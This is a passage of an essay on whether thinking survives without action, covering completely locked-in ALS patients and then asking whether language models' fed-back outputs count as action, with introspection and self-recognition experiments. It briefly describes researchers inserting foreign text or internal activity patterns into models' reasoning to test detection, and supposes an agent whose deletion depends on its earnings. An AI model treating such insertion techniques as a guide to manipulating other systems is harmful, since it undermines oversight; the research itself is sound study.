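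Adama and Bogdan want to use such recordings to choose a good time to communicate. In their 2025 paper, they combined several EEG features into a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a person is to be conscious, and tested it on four people whose ALS was progressing towards CLIS. These patients could still answer questions with their eyes to some extent, so the researchers could compare the score with the accuracy of the answers. Once a patient loses all movement, the researchers have nothing to check the score against.

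Failing senses can also make an interface unusable. The man with the implant had poor vision because his corneas had dried out, so his system relied entirely on sound. One of the two men in Gobert's study was deaf in one ear, and the team had to adapt its interface for him.

The interface may be at fault. If the 2022 team had given up on day 85, their patient would have looked like another case of extinguished thought, even though he later spelled sentences with the same electrodes. But better equipment may not fully solve the problem. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes a man with ALS whose implant turned attempted speech into text with 97.5% accuracy. He could still move his eyes and neck, and nobody has achieved a similar result in CLIS.

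ALS can also damage thinking directly. About 15% of people with the disease have frontotemporal dementia, and Gobert and colleagues put the share with some cognitive or behavioural impairment at up to 80% by the final stage. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that CLIS has no agreed clinical definition, so doctors generally go by whether a person can still communicate. Someone who stops answering because of dementia could therefore receive the same label as someone who can think clearly but can't move. The seven people in the 2008 analysis may have included people in both situations.

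Gobert and colleagues followed one man through what may have been this kind of decline. Three months after he could no longer communicate with his eyes, they asked him to count target sounds in a series. His brain responded clearly to the targets when he was asked to count them, but not when he was asked to imagine something else, so he was evidently following instructions. Ten months later, that response had gone, along with the response to his own name. Both his attempts to use an auditory interface failed. A second man, tested nine months after he had stopped communicating, showed no reliable sign of following instructions.

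Scans showed that both men's brains had shrunk and used unusually little energy throughout. Gobert and colleagues think the two had probably developed a disorder of consciousness as the disease spread. But they also consider that long isolation may have extinguished thought first, with the brain changes following. Their data cannot distinguish these explanations. Studying people with CLIS from a cause that spares the cortex, such as a brainstem stroke, could help. If their thinking also faded over the years, that would support extinction through isolation, whereas if only people with ALS declined, the disease would be the likelier cause.

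Even a combination of failed tests can't prove that someone has stopped thinking. Suppose a person who can think has a 60% chance of failing a given test, and a person who can't think always fails. After one failure, an observer who starts out undecided should be only about 63% confident that the person can't think. After three failures, that would rise to 82%, but only if the tests were independent. Gobert and colleagues used an interface, a counting task and a task in which patients imagined moving through a place, but someone who couldn't hear or remember the instructions would fail all three. They acknowledge that nobody has validated a method for diagnosing the absence of awareness. They advise doctors to discuss possible cognitive decline with patients early, while the patients can still say what care they would want.

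### What one success can refute

Silvoni and colleagues say that a single person could disprove the hypothesis by learning to communicate through an interface after entering CLIS, without having controlled the same interface before. The man in the 2022 study came close to meeting this condition, because controlling the tone was new to him, although he already knew the arrangement of letters from his earlier system. Silvoni and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis needs reformulating and that the length of the paralysis, the person's social support and the quality of the feedback matter.

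His success refutes the claim that goal-directed thought ends as soon as a person can no longer act. It is weaker evidence against the claim that such thought fades gradually, because he had been unable to communicate for only about four months when the tone training began to work. He continued to spell for about another year, but that year doesn't test the gradual version, because his thoughts were having effects again. For example, he could ask for soup and get it.

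It is far more likely that the patient had been thinking all along than that his goal-directed thinking had died out and the training revived it. A defender of the revival account might point out that a rat that has stopped pressing a lever can start again when the food returns. But the patient had to understand what the researchers wanted before he could try to match the tone, and he could change its pitch on the first day. On his second day of free spelling, three weeks after the training began, he thanked Birbaumer and the team, whom he remembered from before he lost communication. It is hard to believe that a few hours of listening to tones had rebuilt his language, memory and gratitude from nothing.

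The reformulated hypothesis is testable only if it says when extinction should occur. Otherwise its defenders can explain any success by saying that the person had not been in CLIS long enough or had unusually good support. A useful study would follow people from before they entered CLIS and compare how long they kept responding to instructions with and without regular feedback. Withholding working communication would be unethical, so the study would have to rely on differences that arise anyway, such as when an interface becomes available or stops working.

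### What would follow if thought did die out

If goal-directed thought always fades after, say, five years without any effect on the world, then action helps to sustain this kind of thought. That doesn't make action part of what thinking is, just as exercise sustains a muscle without being part of what a muscle is. A woman in CLIS would still have been thinking during the years before her thinking faded, without acting on anything outside her. So even the extinction hypothesis implies that minds can exist for a time without bodily action, which contradicts the constitutive claim if "action" means bodily action.

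Perception might also continue after planning stops, so a person who no longer intended anything could perhaps still hear music or feel a hand on her arm. Robinson and colleagues would have to deny this if the extinction of goal-directed thought also removed every selected shift of attention. After the first man in Gobert's study had stopped responding to instructions, his brain still reacted when a sound differed from the ones before it. Many researchers interpret this reaction as a prediction error, which hints that his brain was still making predictions. But the reaction can also occur in unconscious people, so it doesn't show that he heard anything.

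Unlike the fixed-camera system, people in CLIS have acted in the past and may still be able to direct their attention. Their bodies also still regulate temperature and blood pressure, even if a machine does the breathing. Given these advantages, their continuing to think would not show that the fixed-camera system could think. If they stopped thinking, the explanation would not apply to that system either, because it never had any rewarded plans to extinguish.

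Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015), in *Locked-in syndrome*, test theories on which the body is essential to the mind against the case of people who can't move but largely keep their cognitive abilities. They object to the explanation that such people can think because they moved in the past, since it gives the body a merely historical role. They think that sensorimotor theories such as Noë's and theories of extended cognition, on which tools can be part of a person's mind, either have this problem or can't account for locked-in patients as embodied thinkers at all. *Locked-in Syndrome and BCI* (2011) similarly argues that extended cognition is the wrong framework for understanding what a brain-computer interface does for a patient's sense of self.

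Kyselo and Di Paolo's own answer is enactive. They regard the body as an autonomous system, in much the same sense as Kiverstein and colleagues, and cognition as making sense of the world from that system's point of view. On this view, being embodied consists in forms of agency that paralysis does not remove. This fits locked-in people's reports about their lives better than a theory that requires movement. It also distinguishes a woman in CLIS from the fixed-camera system, even if neither ever moves again, because her body has to maintain itself and the camera doesn't.

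The drawback is that "agency" no longer means selecting actions that change one's input. A sleeping person's body maintains itself too, so a defender has to explain which kind of agency is enough for thought. Long-term CLIS could test the answer. If people with an intact cortex stopped having goal-directed thoughts while their bodies kept maintaining themselves, bodily self-maintenance could not be enough for that kind of thinking. If they continued to think, the result would be consistent with both the enactive account and Strawson's view that a mind doesn't need to act on the world.

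## Do a model's own outputs, fed back as inputs, count as action?

The man with the implant could act only by giving answers and spelling words, but he was able to get soup that way. A language model also produces text, and in use it takes every token it produces back as input. If this counts as action, then language models, the best-known example of passive predictors, are not passive when in use.

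Autoregressive generation means producing a sequence one item at a time, with each output added to the input for the next prediction. Given "I'd like a bowl of", software picks the next token, usually at random but favouring those the model rates as more probable. It then adds that token to the text and runs the model again. If it picks "soup", the model next predicts what follows "I'd like a bowl of soup". In pretraining, the next token comes from the training document instead.

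A passive learner can't reduce its average surprise below the entropy of its source, but a generating model is its own source, so it can lower its average surprise by making its output more predictable. If it gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, the word it generates has a surprise of 0.693 nats. If it gives one of them 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average surprise is only 0.056 nats. But even a very simple system can determine its own next input, as a microphone does when it picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and produces a howl of feedback.

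Action must therefore involve more than feedback. The literature on language models and active inference suggests four conditions:

1. The system's outputs change its later inputs.
2. The system treats those outputs as its own doing, not as evidence about the world.
3. The system selects them for their expected effects.
4. Something outside the system answers back.

A system can meet some of these conditions without the others, or meet one only partly. The fixed-camera system meets none. A thermostat changes the temperature it later registers, and that temperature also depends on how the room responds, but the thermostat doesn't compare alternatives. Someone patting her pockets for her keys meets all four.

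### Language models as unusual agents

Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models are atypical active-inference agents. They describe a model's outputs as the active states of a Markov blanket, the set of variables through which a system and its surroundings influence each other. Someone who knew the blanket's complete state would learn nothing more about the inside by examining the outside. The blanket's sensory states carry influence inwards, and its active states carry it outwards. In an animal, these are roughly the sense organs and the muscles; in a language model, they are the text it receives and the tokens it produces.

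A model's tokens affect the world when users publish them, carry out the plans they contain, pass them to other software, or pick up ideas from them. Some of the results end up as text on the internet, which developers use to train later models. So a model could in principle bring the world's text closer to its own predictions. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged that this loop was slow, since developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year. They expected developers to speed it up by training on users' conversations, and perhaps eventually by updating a model continuously.

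An earlier forum version of the argument, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, imagines a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, so training the next model on their writing strengthens the computation that produced it. The post stresses that this could happen even if the model had no intentions or goals.

In this example, outputs do change later inputs through their effects on the world. But nothing selects the explanation because of its expected effect on the internet. The loop also connects different models, so we can say that an agent perceives the results of its own actions only if we treat the whole series of models as one agent. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this, because they require successive models to be similar enough to identify with one another. Having a Markov blanket doesn't show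 that a system selects anything either, since a stone in the sun also has a boundary and warms the air around it.

Acting doesn't require the slow loop, either. Someone with severe amnesia may remember nothing of today by tomorrow, but she can still make tea because she sees the result of each step in time to guide the next. A language model has a comparable loop within a single conversation, since each token it produces is fed back as input.

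Kulveit and colleagues see a different problem with the fast loop. The model's outputs become part of its sensory input, and nothing distinguishes them from text that came from elsewhere. They compare this to delusions of control, in which people experience their own actions as caused by an outside force.

### Mistaking a choice for a clue

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains what goes wrong when a model fails to make this distinction. The problem arises when the model learns from records of an expert who had information the model lacks.

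Suppose two contexts are equally likely. The expert knows which one holds, and picks option A with probability 0.9 in the first context and 0.1 in the second. If a model observes the expert picking A, Bayes' rule raises its probability for the first context from 0.5 to 0.9.

Now the model takes the expert's place. It can't see the context, so it picks A with a probability of 0.5. Suppose it picks A and then treats this A as it would the expert's. It again moves to 0.9 for the first context, and it picks A next time with a probability of 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). After a second A, it gives the first context a probability of 0.988, even though it has received no information. If it had treated its first choice as an intervention, it would have ignored how likely the expert was to pick A, and both contexts would have stayed at 0.5.

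Feedback from the world doesn't necessarily correct the error. Suppose A succeeds 75% of the time in the first context and 25% of the time in the second, and the model tries A first and fails. The probability of the first context should now be 0.25. But if the model took its own choice of A as evidence for the first context, its estimate only falls from 0.9 to 0.75, and it will pick A again 70% of the time.

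Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar problem with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the rest. They show three runs in which an imitator treated its own choices as evidence. In two of these it settled on a wrong machine, in one case choosing it 19 times out of 20. In the three runs where it treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end.

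*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model's own guess could affect what it predicts next. Someone asks who wrote a research paper, and the model guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, people who named a paper's author usually knew who it was, so the model may treat its guess as good evidence and go on as if Maxwell were the author.

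A model is sometimes right to treat its own output as settling a question. If it writes in a story that the detective's mother is Danish, then she is. Ortega and colleagues make the general point that a choice settles a hidden fact if it causes that fact. The model therefore has to distinguish sentences that make something true from sentences that only report it. Confusing the two does little harm when the earlier text has already made the context clear.

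Douglas and colleagues show that experience can reduce the error. They trained a small network on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings of the other five varied, and only the experts knew them. The network learned to predict that the lock would open once the expert had set the switches. When it played alone, it could only guess the five varying settings, but it still predicted success. The researchers then trained it on its own games, with failures labelled as failures, and a measure of its false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%, so it had mainly learned not to treat its guesses as evidence that the lock would open.

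The labels were essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that if people simply add a model's text to its training data, retraining will confirm its delusions. The slow loop through the internet could have this effect whenever nobody checks what the model wrote.

### Agents that have to infer their own movements

An efference copy would help a system distinguish what it did from what happened to it, and Ortega and colleagues draw this comparison themselves. But *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) describes simulated agents that manage without one. These agents must infer their moves from what they observe, and the paper compares them with agents that know which moves they have made. In one task, ten agents of each kind learned to reach the opposite corner of a three-by-three grid in four moves. All ten agents that knew their moves succeeded on the 37th attempt, and all ten of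 the others on the 38th. Success rates later fell in both groups, with the sharpest drops among those that inferred their moves, but the two groups performed comparably overall.

Agents without an efference copy still meet the condition that a system must treat its outputs as its own doing. Their models include the fact that they are following *some* course of action, and this course doesn't depend on anything hidden in the world. They may infer from their new position that they went left, but they don't treat the move as a clue from someone better informed. A language model generating text, by contrast, has an exact record of what it wrote but may lack anything that marks the words as its own.

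So the study counts against requiring a dedicated copy of each command, but not against requiring a system to separate its own contribution from the world's. The task also made movements easy to reconstruct, because the agents could see exactly where they were and a given move from a given square always had the same result.

### Do models recognise their own words?

Kulveit and colleagues imagine a person whose only sensory input comes from dozens of security cameras. She could find herself on the screens by waving a hand. Researchers have tested whether language models can similarly recognize their own output in text, often by presenting a model with words it didn't write as if they were its own.

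*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and replaced the model's answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically answered that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, adding the internal activity pattern associated with bread while the model processed the original sentence. The model now disowned the word less often and sometimes invented a reason for having said it. Adding the pattern only after the word had appeared did not have a similar effect.

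The model's answer therefore depended partly on an internal record of what it had been about to produce, not just on how odd the word was in context. This resembles checking a movement against an efference copy, although here an experimenter could insert a false copy.

The ability is unreliable. In a separate test, Lindsey added a pattern and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly identified the thought only about 20% of the time under the best conditions, though they never reported one when Lindsey had added nothing.

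*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) later measured more directly how often models notice inserted text. The researchers used harmless preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered consistently across seven wordings. They inserted text that argued for the other option, then later asked the model whether any of its text had come from elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and gave no false alarms. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

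Some of this may be recognition of style. Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often when another model had rephrased it. Some models were also more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed. When the researchers asked models only to continue a conversation that contained a replaced message, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, whereas a person whose arm moved by itself would notice without being asked.

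G. and Lindsey found a sign that models recognize their own text without being asked about it. They had five chat models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and measured the entropy of each model's next-word predictions. Every model had its lowest entropy when reading its own answers. The effect was absent in the pretrained version of one of these models, Llama 3.1 70B. In OLMo 3, whose developers released versions from successive stages of training, the effect first appeared after the model had learned from example conversations. Reinforcement learning then strengthened it. The model did not write the example conversations, so a model can begin to respond differently to its own text before it has learned from the results of producing any.

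Lower entropy might simply mean that a model's own phrasing is familiar to it. But G. and Lindsey also found evidence, like Lindsey's, that a model can compare its words with an earlier plan. They asked Llama to think of a food, forced its answer to begin "Haggis is", and asked whether someone had supplied the opening. Then they replaced its internal record of the original request with the record from a request to describe haggis, so that the plan matched the answer. Across five topics, the probability that Llama reported an insertion was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. Afterward, it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

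*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li et al., October 2026) is the most direct study of how models mark their own messages. The researchers placed identical text in a conversation as the model's own message, the user's message or a system instruction. In 13 of the 25 models tested, the internal activity for the model's own message was distinct from the activity for the other two. Seven of these 13 could also identify which messages were theirs, and no model without this distinct activity could.

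Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six models. When they removed it, the models almost never identified their own messages as theirs. When they added it to a user's message, the models identified that message as their own more often, though the effect was sometimes small. The edits also changed behaviour in a guessing game where one player had a secret number. The writer of one message said they had chosen the number, and editing the mark could change which player's role the model took, even though nobody had asked who wrote the message.

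Li and colleagues compare the mark to the signal that stops a singing cricket from responding to its own chirps. The cricket's signal comes from singing, while the mark depends on the message's label. The researchers had written the test messages, but the models still identified them as their own. In ordinary use the label is usually accurate, so the mark could still help a model keep track of what it has done.

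Rajesh Rao's group objected that language models mix up what they sense with what they do. These results suggest that some models have learned to keep the two apart, even though their designers didn't build in a separate part for actions. But a model could correctly mark "Maxwell" as its own word and still treat the guess as evidence. To test for that error, researchers could ask a model about something it can't know, then compare how its confidence in a name changes after it guesses that name with how it changes after a user suggests it. The user might know the answer, so the model's confidence could reasonably rise after the user's suggestion, but not after its own guess.

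### From likely words to useful ones

Sampling from a pretrained model doesn't select words for their effects. The model produces "soup" after "a bowl of" because people often write it there, and it would do so whether or not anyone ever brought soup. Having a model predict what a *successful* person would do next can still fail to make it select outputs for their effects, and Douglas and colleagues use a card game to show why.

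A player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time, and anything else loses. If everyone plays at random, a quarter of those who start with diamonds win and half of those who start with hearts do, so two-thirds of the winners started with hearts. A model that imitates these winners will usually start with hearts too, choosing its first card as if a less competent player would choose the next two. If it started with diamonds instead, it would play diamonds twice more and always win.

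Training the model on the games it wins corrects this. Before this training, it starts with diamonds a third of the time. Repeated rounds raise this share to a half, then two-thirds, then four-fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple environments, the model's strategy converges to an optimal one as this training is repeated.

Reinforcement learning also trains language models on what they produce. A model generates answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common version includes a penalty for moving too far from the original predictions. The ideal result is then

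new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, only the second earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. Training should raise the second answer's probability to about 0.65. Douglas and colleagues note that this version of reinforcement learning and active inference can be seen as equivalent formulations of one theory.

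After a model learns from rewards, its probabilities are no longer a forecast of what someone would write. Kenny says that a language model's probabilities are only a forecast, while an organism's are also a standard. That contrast therefore fits pretrained models much better than models that have learned from rewards. The change also supports another objection from Rao's group, that rewards make a predictor less faithful to its data. However, G. and Lindsey found that chat models' predictions were much more spread out on users' messages and ordinary web text than on the models' own messages. Apparently, a model's predictions can narrow for its own text while staying spread out for other people's.

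A training process can select outputs for their effects without the *model* doing so. Natural selection favoured blinking because it protects the eye, but someone who blinks at a fly hasn't compared alternatives. Rewards might likewise give a model good habits without the ability to predict their effects. Good habits aren't enough for Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026). In *Active Inference*, they require an agent's action to follow from its beliefs and preferences through a comparison of expected free energy, in steps an observer can trace. Researchers can inspect the beliefs, preferences and comparison in the models that Wilson and colleagues build. Nobody writes these components into a language model, so researchers have to find out whether it has learned something equivalent.

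### When something answers back

Tools make selection easier to test, because they return results that the model didn't write. By late 2026, leading models routinely work as agents, issuing commands and using the results to decide what to do next. Li and colleagues describe the running text in such an agent as containing the model's earlier actions, tool results and user input.

Suppose an agent is looking for a fault that is equally likely to be in any of a program's four parts. Testing two parts together has an expected information gain of 1 bit, while testing one part has an expected gain of only 0.81 bits. An agent that chooses the first test does what active inference recommends, but it may only be copying programmers, much as the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained learned from recordings how to experiment. A better way to check would be to tell the agent that the fault is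 probably in the third part, or that one test takes an hour, and see whether its choices change sensibly across many unfamiliar programs. If they did, habit could explain them only if the habits had much the same effect as comparing expected results.

The agent can also change one line of the program and run it again. This is an intervention, like switching on a lamp on the control panel, even though the agent does it by producing text.

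Wilson and colleagues measure agency by *empowerment*, the most information that an agent's choice of action can pass to its later observations. The fixed-camera system's empowerment is zero. A system that can press any of four buttons, each reliably lighting a different lamp, has an empowerment of 2 bits. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would score 16.6 bits per token just for reading back its own output, even if nobody else saw the text. To apply the measure to a language model, one would have to count only observations that come from outside the model, such as test results and users' replies.

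Many models write working notes before they answer, and these notes receive no outside reply. Writing "check the units again" can change how a model processes a problem, much as a person can redirect her attention by reminding herself of something. Anyone who regards a paralysed woman's deliberate recall of a song as action can't rule these notes out just for lack of an outside reply. The fourth condition is therefore necessary for acting on the world, but not for covert action. Whether working notes count as covert action depends on whether the model selects them for their effect on its later processing.

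Lindsey found that models can also change their processing without changing their text. When told to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, the models represented aquariums more strongly in their internal activity than when told not to think about them. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had a similar effect. This is weak evidence of covert action, because the prompt's wording may have changed the activity directly, without the model comparing alternatives.

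"Passive" is thus a much better description of pretraining than of a model working as an agent. Pezzulo and colleagues' criticism of passive AI is mainly about training, and it still applies there. In deployment, an agent's outputs affect the world, which changes its later inputs. It is less certain whether the agent treats those outputs as its own actions, because most of the evidence comes from short conversations. G. and Lindsey note that they did not test agents whose own text alternates with large amounts of text from tools and documents. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on agents' tasks produces the internal mark they found. One of the models that has it, Qwen3.8-27B, shares its design with two earlier versions that lack it, so the design alone can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues propose comparing versions of a model from before and after such training.

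### Acting in text without needing anything

Someone who ties action to bodily needs can accept all this and still deny that a language model acts in the way that matters for having a mind. Kulveit and colleagues reply to part of this view by distinguishing having a tangible body from being physically situated, which means interacting with some part of the physical world. Language models are embodied in the second sense. This distinction and the case of the man with the implant are both good answers to the complaint that text isn't a real medium for action. But the man wanted soup because he had a body to feed and could be uncomfortable, whereas a model that orders soup for a user needs neither the soup nor the user's approval to keep existing.

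Designers could make an agent's continued existence depend on the text it produces. For example, it might have to earn money online to pay for its computing, and its owners would delete it if the money ran out. Kiverstein and colleagues would probably not count this as a need of the agent's own, because on their account a system's processes have to keep one another going, and here the owners impose the threat from outside.

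Self-sustaining habits, which they suggest might play the role of metabolism in a robot, might also play that role in a model. In current reinforcement learning, a model's habits persist because its trainers reward them. But if a model kept learning while in use, its habits might bring about the replies that strengthened them. This is close to the tight loop that Kulveit and colleagues expected, and it could happen entirely in text. Such habits would sustain themselves in one sense, but it's doubtful that this would make anything good or bad for the model, since nail-biting also sustains itself and a person may be better off without it.
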